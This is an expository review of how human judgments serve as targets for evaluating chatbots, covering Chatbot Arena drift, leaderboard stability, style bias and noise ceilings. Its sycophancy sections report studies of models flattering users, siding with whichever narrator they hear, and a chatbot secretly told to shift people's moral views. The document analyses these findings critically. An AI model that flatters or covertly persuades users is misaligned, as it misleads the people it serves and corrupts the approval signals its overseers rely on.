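The identifiers are a weak point because they come from network addresses. A family or an office may share an address, and one person may vote from home, from a phone and later from a new address assigned by their internet provider. So the "same voter" may be two people, and a "newcomer" may be a regular on a new connection. The trend within an address nearly matches the overall trend, which would happen if most individuals had become stricter, but also if addresses revealed nothing about who was voting. If addresses identified people even moderately well, the result counts against a change in the crowd alone, which should have produced a much smaller rise within an address than overall.

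The obvious explanation for voters becoming stricter is that they had used better AI, but nobody has tested this directly. Seeing a strong model in one battle didn't make people harsher in the next, so any such effect must build up slowly. The average model on Arena also improved almost linearly over these months, so anything else that grew steadily would fit the data equally well.

### Fixed models as a yardstick

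A leaderboard's operators can remove most of the drift, whatever its cause, by measuring it on models that haven't changed. Suppose visitors reject both answers in 15% of one model's battles in January and 22% in June. If rejections on other fixed pairs rose by 6 points over the same months, the model's adjusted figure for June is 16%, which is 1 point worse than January rather than 7.

Chen and colleagues made this adjustment for 18 frequently judged models, estimating the monthly shift for each one only from pairs that didn't include it. Before the adjustment, 17 of the 18 appeared to be getting significantly worse. Afterwards three did, and the average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

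This method removes anything that affects all models alike, including harder prompts, so its success doesn't show that voters caused the drift. Removing all of these effects is mostly an advantage for a leaderboard. Showing visitors old prompts with saved answers would be a stricter test of whether voters changed, because it would also keep the prompts the same.

The unadjusted rejection rate is also useful. If people now need more from a chatbot than they did in 2023, it shows how many of them are dissatisfied today. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing it alongside the adjusted one. They also warn developers who train on labels such as "acceptable" that labels from 2023 and 2024 may reflect different standards. Their data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether standards have kept rising since.

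### Why near-copies break the one-score rule

Comparisons between models may have been stable in 2024, but a single score per model doesn't always predict them well. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that they fail for closely related models. For example, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B are a large and a small model of the same generation. Based on their results against the same other models, the large one should win 60.3% of the decisive votes between them. It won 64.7% of 7,797, about 340 more than expected.

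The Bradley–Terry model works in log-odds, so that is the natural scale for comparing the two figures:

$$\frac{\ln(0.647/0.353)}{\ln(0.603/0.397)} = \frac{0.606}{0.418} \approx 1.45$$

The direct votes between the two Llamas are therefore 1.45 times as decisive as their other results imply. Relative to unrelated models, Bakshi and colleagues found an average multiplier of 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes within the same generation and 1.12 for other pairs from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

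Tastes unrelated to overall quality could produce this pattern. Suppose some visitors love bullet points and others hate them. When a model that uses bullet points is compared with one that writes in paragraphs, those tastes push votes in both directions and bring the result closer to even. When two siblings both use bullet points, visitors decide by other differences, such as which answer is correct, so the better sibling wins more often.

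Bakshi and colleagues express this as a correlation ρ between the random ups and downs in how much people like two models' answers. If unrelated models have a correlation of zero, then

$$k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}$$

where k is the multiplier. A k of 1.37 corresponds to a ρ of 0.47. In line with this explanation, pairs of models that word their answers similarly also get more decisive votes. In votes from 2025, similar wording accounted for nearly all of the family effect, but in votes from 2024 it didn't.

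The multiplier of 1.37 applies only to votes that pick a winner. Versions of the same model also tie more often than unrelated models do, in 44% of votes compared with 35%. Counting ties as half a win lowers the multiplier to 1.19.

None of this changes the leaderboard much. A multiplier widens the gap between two models from the same family but can't reverse it, and about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. After correcting for family ties, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.9999, and no model moved by more than 8 points.

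The error matters more to a company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. In simulations, about 260 votes directly comparing the two versions estimated that win rate to within about 3 points. Votes comparing them with other models left an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many there were. Reward models may have a similar problem, since developers often train them on two answers from the same model, but Bakshi and colleagues found only mixed evidence of that problem.

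### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues searched a public set of 57,477 Arena votes for those that most affected the rankings. Removing two of them changed first place from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the version originally in second place had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Upsets like these move a score the most, for the same reason that a flipped label initially changes a reward model more on a clear pair than on a close one.

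The test used by Huang and colleagues mainly detects a narrow lead, so its result does not make the votes worthless. They also ran it on 109,892 basketball games, whose results don't depend on opinion, and needed to remove only 17 to change the top team. Removing votes at random does less damage. When they randomly removed 1% of the Arena votes, about 575 each time, the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials.

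Arena has also ranked models by confidence intervals, so that models whose intervals overlap can share a place. Under that method, changing which models shared first place took 29 votes instead of two. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) set a stricter condition, that two neighbouring models swap places and end up with intervals that don't overlap. Across seven datasets, this took on average about 13 times as many changes as a simple swap. They also found that 30 random changes to the Arena votes barely affected the overall order.

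Removing a whole model can change the rankings far more. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model, along with its 6.2% of the votes, 28 others changed rank, one of them by ten places. Retiring a model could have a similar effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticizes Arena for retiring models without notice and for letting companies test models privately and publish selected scores. If a company tests several equally good versions and publishes only the best score, that score will tend to be too high. Arena's current policy is to list retired models publicly and to mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version.

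### What a tie means

Counting a draw as one win and one loss assumes that the two models are about equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on three sets of Arena battles, of which 30% to 40% were draws. It used four rating systems to predict each battle from the earlier ones. When the systems ignored draws, their predictions improved by 0.5% to 3% on average, even though the battles to be predicted still included draws. Leaving out the same number of battles at random didn't help.

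Draws were hardly more likely when two models had similar ratings, but they were 37% more likely on the questions GPT-4.1 labeled easiest and 35% more likely on those it labeled most objective. For example, two models of very different strength will both say Paris when asked for the capital of France.

That explanation doesn't fit every draw. In Chen and colleagues' data, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", about 36% in total, so Tang and colleagues' draws probably include both. A tie on an easy question may mean both answers were perfect, while "both are bad" means neither was acceptable. A ranking that treats the two votes alike loses the only information visitors give about absolute quality.

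### Length and formatting

People also tend to vote for longer answers with more formatting. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the difference in length, and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists, to the ranking formula. For length they used

$$z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

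so that 40 words against 20 counts as a much bigger difference (0.33) than 520 against 500 (0.02). The formula then estimates how much each feature helps to win votes and removes that help from the models' scores. Length had the largest effect by far. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

Adjusted scores have been Arena's default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), but they aren't necessarily more accurate. A longer answer may win because it looks thorough or because it explains more, and Li and his co-authors acknowledge that their method can't separate these two causes. If longer answers often have better content, the adjustment also removes some credit for that content.

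The most recent evidence comes from Compar:IA, a similar site backed by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models and found that bold text and a varied vocabulary were the features most consistently associated with winning. Arena's formula adjusts for bold text but not for vocabulary, so its adjusted scores still don't measure substance alone.

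Developers have an incentive to exploit these tastes. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Wide gaps and narrow ones

LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduced the code behind the rankings, includes a sample top ten based on votes from 2025, without the style adjustment. The last column below shows uncertainty using Arena's current method. A model's best possible rank assumes that its true score is at the top of its interval and that every other model's is at the bottom of its own. The worst possible rank assumes the reverse.

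| Model | Score | 95% interval | Possible ranks among the ten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,124 | 1,118 to 1,131 | 1 |
| o3 | 1,079 | 1,073 to 1,086 | 2 to 9 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1,078 | 1,071 to 1,085 | 2 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,061 | 1,055 to 1,067 | 6 to 10 |

These votes support the claim that Arena's visitors preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3. The 45-point lead is modest, equivalent to winning about 56% of the time, but many times larger than the uncertainty. At least in 2024, differences of this kind persisted while visitors' standards rose. The votes don't support ranking either o3 or ChatGPT-4o above the other. Their gap of about one point predicts a win rate of 50.2%, and removing a few votes or adjusting differently for style could reverse it. The intervals account only for chance in which votes came in, so they make narrow gaps look more certain than they are.

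These scores are built from comparisons alone, so they can't show whether any of the ten models gave good answers. The "both are bad" votes are the only evidence about that, and without fixed models to compare against, a rise in those votes could mean either that the answers got worse or that visitors became harder to please.

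## Sycophancy and the conflict between users' approval and outsiders' verdicts

When users ask a chatbot whether they treated a friend badly and then rate its reply, they are judging an answer about themselves. They may like the reply because it takes their side, while a stranger who reads the same exchange may think they owe the friend an apology. Both reactions are human judgments, and a developer could use either as the target. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them excessively, and calling agreement or flattery excessive assumes a standard other than the user's approval.

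### The update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company initially judged that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so OpenAI's account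 doesn't show how much of the problem the ratings caused.

The tests before the launch looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But that trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured the same approval the model had been trained to win. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the users' positive reactions. It later described this as "the wrong call".

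OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add sycophancy tests and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. Measuring satisfaction later still leaves users as the judges, but a sycophancy test can fail a model that users like, so its standard has to come from a source other than users.

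### Verdicts from a Reddit forum

One source of such a standard is r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters answer with one of five labels, listed in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026). They can blame the poster (YTA, "You're the Asshole"), the other person (NTA, "Not the Asshole"), everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

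Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, built a benchmark partly on these verdicts and tested 11 models. They used 2,000 posts whose authors the forum had blamed, along with 3,027 general requests for advice. A language model checked whether each reply validated the user's feelings, hedged instead of giving clear guidance, or accepted the user's framing of the problem. For each behaviour, the score compares the model with people who answered the same request:

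$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\left(s_{\text{model}}(p) - s_{\text{human}}(p)\right)$$

Here s is 1 if the reply to request p shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. On the general requests, models validated the user 72% of the time and people 22%, which gives a score of 0.50.

A high ELEPHANT score isn't always a fault, because kindness raises it too. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a rival test, reports that replies written to minimize all three behaviours pass ELEPHANT, but most fail the *FIGS* check for appropriate validation because they are too cold. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the right amount of affirmation depends on context, and they leave open what ideal behaviour would be.

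The forum's verdicts can hide disagreement among readers, which makes them a less firm standard than they seem. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that models sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 cases, compared with 0% for humans. The human figure is 0% because the researchers treated the top comment's label as the human verdict and kept only posts where that label was YTA ("you're the asshole"). Suppose 60 of 100 readers blame a poster, 40 don't, and the top comment sides with the majority. The benchmark then records that no humans took the poster's side, although a reader picked at random would do so 40% of the time.

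Using only posts whose authors the forum blamed also makes harshness look like honesty. In *Social Sycophancy*, an earlier version of the ELEPHANT paper, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) included 2,000 posts whose authors the forum had cleared. They asked models for a one-word verdict on each post:

| Model | Cleared posters the forum blamed | Blamed posters the forum cleared |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 5% |
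| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Scout, asked for direct and critical advice | 8% | 77% |

In the first column, Gemini looks the least sycophantic of the three unprompted models, but it also blamed nearly half of the people the forum had cleared. Asking Llama for criticism almost stopped it from clearing people the forum had blamed, but doubled how often it blamed people the forum had cleared.

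The verdicts have weaknesses as a target. Commenters hear only the poster's side. They choose which posts to judge and can read earlier verdicts before giving their own, so the votes aren't all independent. Cheng and colleagues call the verdicts an imperfect proxy. They note that one analysis found the forum too inclined to clear people, while other critics think it too harsh. They also note that strangers may give different advice than friends would.

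Cheng and colleagues found that their main result held when they used judgments from online crowdworkers instead of the forum's, which makes the forum's particular membership a less likely explanation. The problem of one-sided accounts remains, because the crowdworkers also read only the poster's version.

### The same quarrel told by the other side

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether models take whichever side they hear, which doesn't depend on whether the forum is right. They had GPT-4o rewrite 1,591 posts, all by people the forum had cleared, from the other person's point of view. In one original, someone asks whether they were wrong to refuse to help their mother after she said "you know nothing". In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. GPT-4o cleared both. On average, models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs.

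This measure requires only a consistent position, so a model with unusual morals can still do well. It also seems to capture something other than general inconsistency. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model to argue about moral dilemmas. On hard cases, its verdict changed with the order of the options half as often after training. But the model still cleared both narrators in 44.0% of pairs, compared with 45.3% before training.

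Clearing both narrators isn't always sycophantic, though. The forum has a label for quarrels in which nobody is at fault, but the benchmark allows only YTA or NTA. A model that blames neither person therefore has to answer NTA twice, much as Moral Machine visitors who wanted equal treatment had to pick someone to save. (A model that blamed every narrator would get a perfect score.)

The rewriting can also change the facts. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week project by Wang, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. If the mother's version leaves out the worst thing she did, clearing her may be a reasonable response to what she wrote.

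Cheng and colleagues say that humans would endorse only one side of such a conflict, whatever their norms. That is true of someone who knows both stories and blames one person, but it is less obvious for readers who see only one version. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether these readers change their verdicts when someone retells a post. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold thousands of posts in different voices, but they collected verdicts only from language models, which can't substitute for human verdicts. Framing experiments on other moral questions suggest that some readers would change sides, but not how many.

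Researchers could run a simple experiment, showing the original posts to one group of readers and the rewritten ones to another. If 80% of the first group cleared the original narrator and 45% of the second cleared the narrator of the rewritten posts, at least 25% of such readers would clear whichever narrator they heard from (80 + 45 − 100). Models that did so at the same rate would be no more sycophantic than people, so it would be fairer to compare the models' 48% with the human rate than with zero.

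### How flattering advice affects people

Cheng and colleagues also tested how people respond when a chatbot takes their side. Across two experiments, 1,605 participants each imagined that they had written one of four forum posts. The top comment on each post had blamed its author, but GPT-4o had said the author was not at fault. Participants then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the top comment.

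Participants who read the approving reply rated themselves 1.5 to 2 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 1 to 1.5 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the reply as better. Training a model on these ratings would therefore teach it to approve of behavior that training on the forum's verdicts would teach it to criticize.

In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real past conflict with a chatbot for eight rounds. Compared with those who got a critical chatbot, those who got a flattering one felt more in the right by about 1 point and less willing to make amends by about half a point. They also rated its answers about 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In written comments, similar shares of people described the flattering chatbot (7%) and the critical one (8%) as objective.

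The live experiment provides weaker evidence about whether the flattered participants were mistaken, because no outsider had judged their disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, explain that they deliberately chose ambiguous kinds of conflict. They told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, whatever the user had done. Some participants had presumably behaved well, so it would be reasonable for them to be unwilling to apologize.

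The experiments also had no neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues say that people often took neutral replies as approval. Without a neutral condition, or ratings from before the conversation, we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. And a 9% advantage over a chatbot that condemns everybody doesn't show that people would prefer flattery to an honest, sympathetic answer.

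In existing preference data, people seem to favor a gentle tone more clearly than agreement with the user's account. Cheng and colleagues looked at 1,404 requests for personal advice in PRISM and two other datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more hedging than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some users who found ChatGPT's feedback meaningless because it would validate anything, and others who said its support improved their mental health. An outsider who reads only one exchange may not know which kind of user is asking.

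### Approval now and regret later

If a flattering answer leads to a bad decision, the user may regret it and might then agree with the outsider's judgment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An automated classifier flagged conversations that risked giving users false beliefs, or in which users left a moral judgment or personal decision to the model. It separately flagged signs that harm had already happened, such as a user saying "it wasn't me" about a Claude-drafted message they had sent.

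| Possible harm | Thumbs-up rate when there was a risk | Thumbs-up rate when there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Moral judgments that weren't the user's own | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions that didn't fit the user's values | Above average | Well below average |

Unlike people who regret a message, people who have adopted a false belief usually don't know that something went wrong. This is a problem for OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction, because waiting helps only if the user finds out about the mistake. A chatbot that convinces someone of a conspiracy theory may keep their approval indefinitely.

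The comparison is indirect, however. Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations instead of asking the same person to rate an answer twice. The classifier often flagged actual harm because users expressed regret, so the low ratings for those conversations aren't surprising. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. A better study would ask people to rate a piece of advice when they receive it and again a month later, after they have acted on it or decided not to.

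Even a rating given on the spot depends on more than the answer. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people rated an AI's empathy more highly if they had asked to talk to an AI than if they had asked for a human. The AI's empathy, as coded by a language model, did not differ significantly between the two groups. In the same experiment, receiving AI support shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it.

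### When the chatbot changes the judge

A chatbot may also change the moral standards that people use to judge it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. Each participant then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating. For another four, they talked about something other than morality. They rated the scenarios again straight afterwards, and 47 did so once more about two weeks later.

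| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stricter judgment | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgment | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| No persuasion | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

According to the paper's abstract, the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. The averages moved further, but neither change after the first day was statistically significant. In the lenient condition, the average fell another 0.17 points, and ratings of the scenarios without persuasion fell by the same amount. The data are consistent with a shift that lasted two weeks, but they are weak evidence that it grew.

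The design also makes the original shift hard to measure. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5, so it always pushed towards the middle. Unusually high or low ratings tend to move that way on a retest anyway, because some of them were partly chance. The average first rating was about 6.06. If two ratings of the same scenario correlated at 0.8, people who started at 3.19 would be expected to give

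$$6.06 + 0.8 \times (3.19 - 6.06) = 3.76$$

without any persuasion. That would account for almost half of the immediate rise to 4.44. The scenarios without persuasion don't rule this out, because they mixed high and low first ratings, which would drift in opposite directions and cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have been a more convincing safeguard.

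The title's reference to "moral values" overstates the results too. Participants also rated how severely each wrongdoer should be punished, and the overall effect on those ratings had disappeared after two weeks. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants didn't notice the manipulation. But someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a position and still like it.

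Estimating the size of the effect would require larger experiments, but even a small effect matters for measuring alignment. Suppose a model's answers correspond to a 4 on the nine-point scale and a user's opinion is a 7. If a conversation with the model moves the user to 6, the gap shrinks from three points to two. Any alignment score based on that gap improves, although the model's answers have not changed. Training that rewards a high score would then reward persuading users as well as responding to what people want.

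Developers can prevent this by recording people's opinions before they talk to the model, or by asking people who haven't used it. But if the model gave the user a good argument, as it may have, the earlier opinion is out of date. Telling growth from noise is as hard here as it was with the kidney patients, though it would help to test the new opinion against the best opposing arguments from a source other than the model. People whom the model hasn't influenced will also become harder to find, since the forum's voters and the company's expert testers may be taking advice from the same chatbot.

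## What unstable judgments do to an alignment score

People who change their answers limit how well any model can predict them. Suppose someone choosing between two options departs from their usual answer with probability e, independently each time. Two of their answers agree if both are the usual answer or both are departures:

$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e)$$

A model that always predicts the usual answer is right with probability 1 − e. If e is below one half, no other prediction does better on average, so 1 − e is the noise ceiling. The table uses the lowest and highest average rates that Keswani and colleagues found for pairs of kidney patients.

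| Departure rate (e) | Two answers agree | Noise ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|
| 6% | 88.7% | 94% |
| 20% | 68% | 80% |

The ceiling is higher than the retest agreement because a person can depart from their usual answer on either occasion, while the model's prediction stays the same. A model can therefore match people more often than they match themselves. A perfect copy of a person, including their inconsistency, would match them only 68% of the time when e is 20%, so a model can score higher by being more consistent than people are.

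Wavering also squeezes models' scores together, much as randomly flipped labels shrink a reward model's margins. If a model predicts the usual answer on a share a of the questions, its measured accuracy is

$$e + (1-2e)a$$

With e at 20%, two models that match people's usual answers 90% and 80% of the time score 74% and 68%. Their order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. If researchers test each model on a separate sample, they need about four and a half times as many answers to establish the smaller gap with the same confidence.

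People waver more on some questions than on others, but the formula assumes they waver equally on all of them. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) compared a language model with people on 68 questions. The model tended to do worse on the questions that people answered less consistently (a rank correlation of 0.64). This is partly because the ceiling is lower on those questions, and may also be partly because ambiguous questions are hard for everyone. Either way, a benchmark full of close calls will give lower scores than one full of easy cases, so their scores aren't comparable.

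### Several ceilings for the same data

Researchers often use retest agreement as the benchmark. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and had a model imitate them. In the latest version of the paper, Claude Opus 5.5 used a person's interview and some of their survey answers to predict their other answers to the General Social Survey, and it was correct 72.8% of the time. People repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time after two weeks. Always guessing the most common answer would have been correct 59.3% of the time.

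The true ceiling could be well above 79.5%. If everyone wavered equally on two-option questions, 79.5% agreement would mean an e of 11.6% and a ceiling of 88.4%. Some of the survey's questions have more than two options, which raises this ceiling to at most 89.2%. Under Converse's "black and white" model, 41% of the answers would be coin tosses and the rest would never change, so the best predictor would get all of the firm answers and half of the tosses, or 79.5%. Claude covered two-thirds of the distance from the score from always guessing the most common answer to the lower ceiling, but less than half of the distance to the higher one.

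The ceiling also depends on whose answer the model has to predict. If 70% of people always prefer A and 30% always prefer B, everyone's judgment is stable, but a model that gives everyone the same answer can be right at most 70% of the time. A model that tailors its answer to each person could reach 100%. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) estimated a ceiling for the first kind of model by predicting each person's choice from the majority vote of nine others. Including the person's own vote gave an upper bound, which is slightly too high because each choice is used to help predict itself.

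Averaged ratings have two ceilings that are easy to confuse. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, collected about 17 ratings of how strongly people associate a phrase such as "a chiseled jawline" with each of three gender categories. They report both how well a typical rater's answers correlate with the average of the others and the highest correlation an ideal model could reach with the average.

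A typical rater's correlation with the average of the other raters can be far below the highest correlation a model could reach. If only a fifth of the variance in single ratings reflects differences between the phrases, a typical rater correlates at 0.40 with the average of 16 others. But averaging 17 ratings cancels most of the noise. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average has a reliability of 0.81, so an ideal model could correlate with it at √0.81, or 0.90. Wan and colleagues' best predictor reached 0.76 on ratings it hadn't seen. In this example, that would be nearly twice the typical rater's figure but still clearly below the maximum.

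### Correcting a correlation for noise

Random variation weakens correlations because it spreads the answers out without making them track anything. Psychologists have a standard remedy, the correction for attenuation, which Charles Spearman devised:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_{\text{people}}\;\rho_{\text{model}}}}$$

The two ρs are the reliabilities of the people's answers and the model's. Researchers usually estimate them by asking the same questions again. Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between people's answers and the simulations' on questions with ordered options. The correction raised it to 0.74. Nearly all of the increase comes from people's retest correlation of 0.76, since dividing 0.64 by √0.76 gives 0.73.

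The formula also gives a ceiling for correlations. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), 2,058 people answered 49 questions twice, about four weeks apart, and the retest correlation was 0.612. A model that always gave each person's stable opinion would correlate with one round of their answers at √0.612, or about 0.78.

A corrected correlation estimates how well the model would match people if neither of them wavered. The correction assumes that errors are independent. If the same misleading wording pushes people in the same direction both times, their answers look reliable and the correction doesn't remove the error. If people really change their minds between tests, the correction treats the change as noise and overstates how well the model matches them. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in level, so a model that rates everything 20 points more harmful than people do can still correlate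 perfectly with them.

Low reliability makes the correction unstable. If the observed correlation is 0.15 and the model is perfectly steady, a human reliability of 0.04 gives a corrected value of 0.75, while 0.01 gives an impossible 1.5. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) had a related problem when comparing models with survey averages from many societies. It had to exclude a scenario from the corrected average if the model's reliability on it wasn't positive, for instance because the model had given every society the same rating. Excluding these scenarios is reasonable, but it removes some of the cases where the model showed the least cultural variation.

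They estimated the survey's noise by splitting each society's respondents in two, which gave an average ceiling of 0.90. But both halves presumably answered the same translation, so a translation error would appear in both and look like signal.

### What more raters can't fix

Suppose 400 people rate how harmful a request is, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the average is 20/√400, or 1 point. If the wording of the question raises ratings by 10 points on average, the typical total error is

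$$\sqrt{10^2 + \frac{20^2}{400}} = \sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$$

With four raters, the total error would be 14.1 points, so adding the first few hundred people helps a lot. With 40,000 raters, it would still be 10.0005 points, but the published margin of error would be only about 0.2 points either way.

(This treats the other wording as correct. If neither wording has a better claim, the 10 points are a range within which the target is undefined, and more raters don't narrow that either.)

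A shift of this size can change which model looks better. If one model rates the request at 50 and another at 58, a human average of 52 is 2 points from the first model and 6 from the second, so the first looks better. With an average of 62, the second looks better because it is 4 points away and the first is 12. Adding the same amount to every human rating doesn't cancel out in a score that measures distance from the human average. It does cancel out when researchers only compare human ratings with one another, which is why fixed reference models help Arena separate stricter voters from worse answers.

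### Experts, crowds and the order of a leaderboard

The choice of annotators can also change the judgments a model is scored against. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between the answers of six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of them, so a "majority" often depended on how the analyst broke ties. Jha avoided this by keeping only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. On 9.2% of these, the experts and the crowdworkers picked opposite winners.

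This doesn't show that experts want different things from the crowd. Even if the two pools were identical and every annotator independently picked the more popular answer 82% of the time, two pairs of annotators would still pick opposite winners on about 9% of the items where the members of each pair agree with each other. The dataset has only two experts per item, so it can't show how often one pair of experts would disagree with another.

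Despite the clashes, the two pools ranked the six models identically. Reversals in a model's favour offset reversals against it, and changing the pool moved a model's win rate by only about 1.9 percentage points (the standard deviation across models). Jha warns against taking much comfort from the identical rankings. The difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and neighbours in the ranking swap places if that difference exceeds the gap between them. The closest pair was 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping.

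Jha then estimated what would happen on larger leaderboards:

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that the order changes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 |

These figures assume that the shifts are the same size on a larger leaderboard, follow a bell curve and are independent across models. They also assume that the models are evenly spread over the same 20-point range. Jha is somewhat more confident in the figures because resampling the real data changed the order 28% of the time, matching the estimate for six models.

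The match looks like a coincidence. The real leaderboard wasn't evenly spaced, and a whole leaderboard is at least as likely to change as its closest pair. By the same method, that pair had a 38% chance of changing. With the real gaps, the method gives roughly 60% for the whole leaderboard. Resampling gives a lower figure because it keeps the shifts these two pools happened to produce, whereas the estimate treats the shifts as newly drawn.

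The 0.86 for ten models is therefore rough, but not obviously too high. Uneven spacing puts some models closer together and makes swaps more likely. But similar models may shift together, which would make swaps less likely, and six models are too few to check whether they do. The estimate also counts any single swap, and a swap between models half a point apart matters little to anyone choosing between them.

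The individual labels matter more to developers who use them one at a time. Three AI judges agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 points, so whether a judge agrees with humans depends partly on which humans the developer hired. Jha tested only the judges but suspects that training a reward model on individual labels raises the same problem.

### Which kind of stability the purpose requires

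Whether a changed answer is a problem depends on the annotators' role. Coyne describes three such roles: extending the designers' judgment, giving evidence, and deciding with authority.

When annotators extend the designers' judgment, every departure from what the designers would have said is an error. Coyne's example of a suitable task is choosing a chatbot's tone, where the company is entitled to its own taste. Majority votes are usually good enough here. But testing annotators against the designers' own labels assumes that the designers would give the same labels again. If they relabel a sample a month later and match only 80% of their earlier labels, the company's policy isn't settled enough for anyone to extend it.

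People's judgments can be good evidence about facts even when individuals waver. If 101 people independently have a 60% chance of being right about a medicine's dose, their majority is right about 98% of the time. A shared mistake is much worse than individual wavering, because most people can repeat it consistently and outvote the few who know better. Catching such a mistake requires a source outside the group, such as a pharmacology reference.

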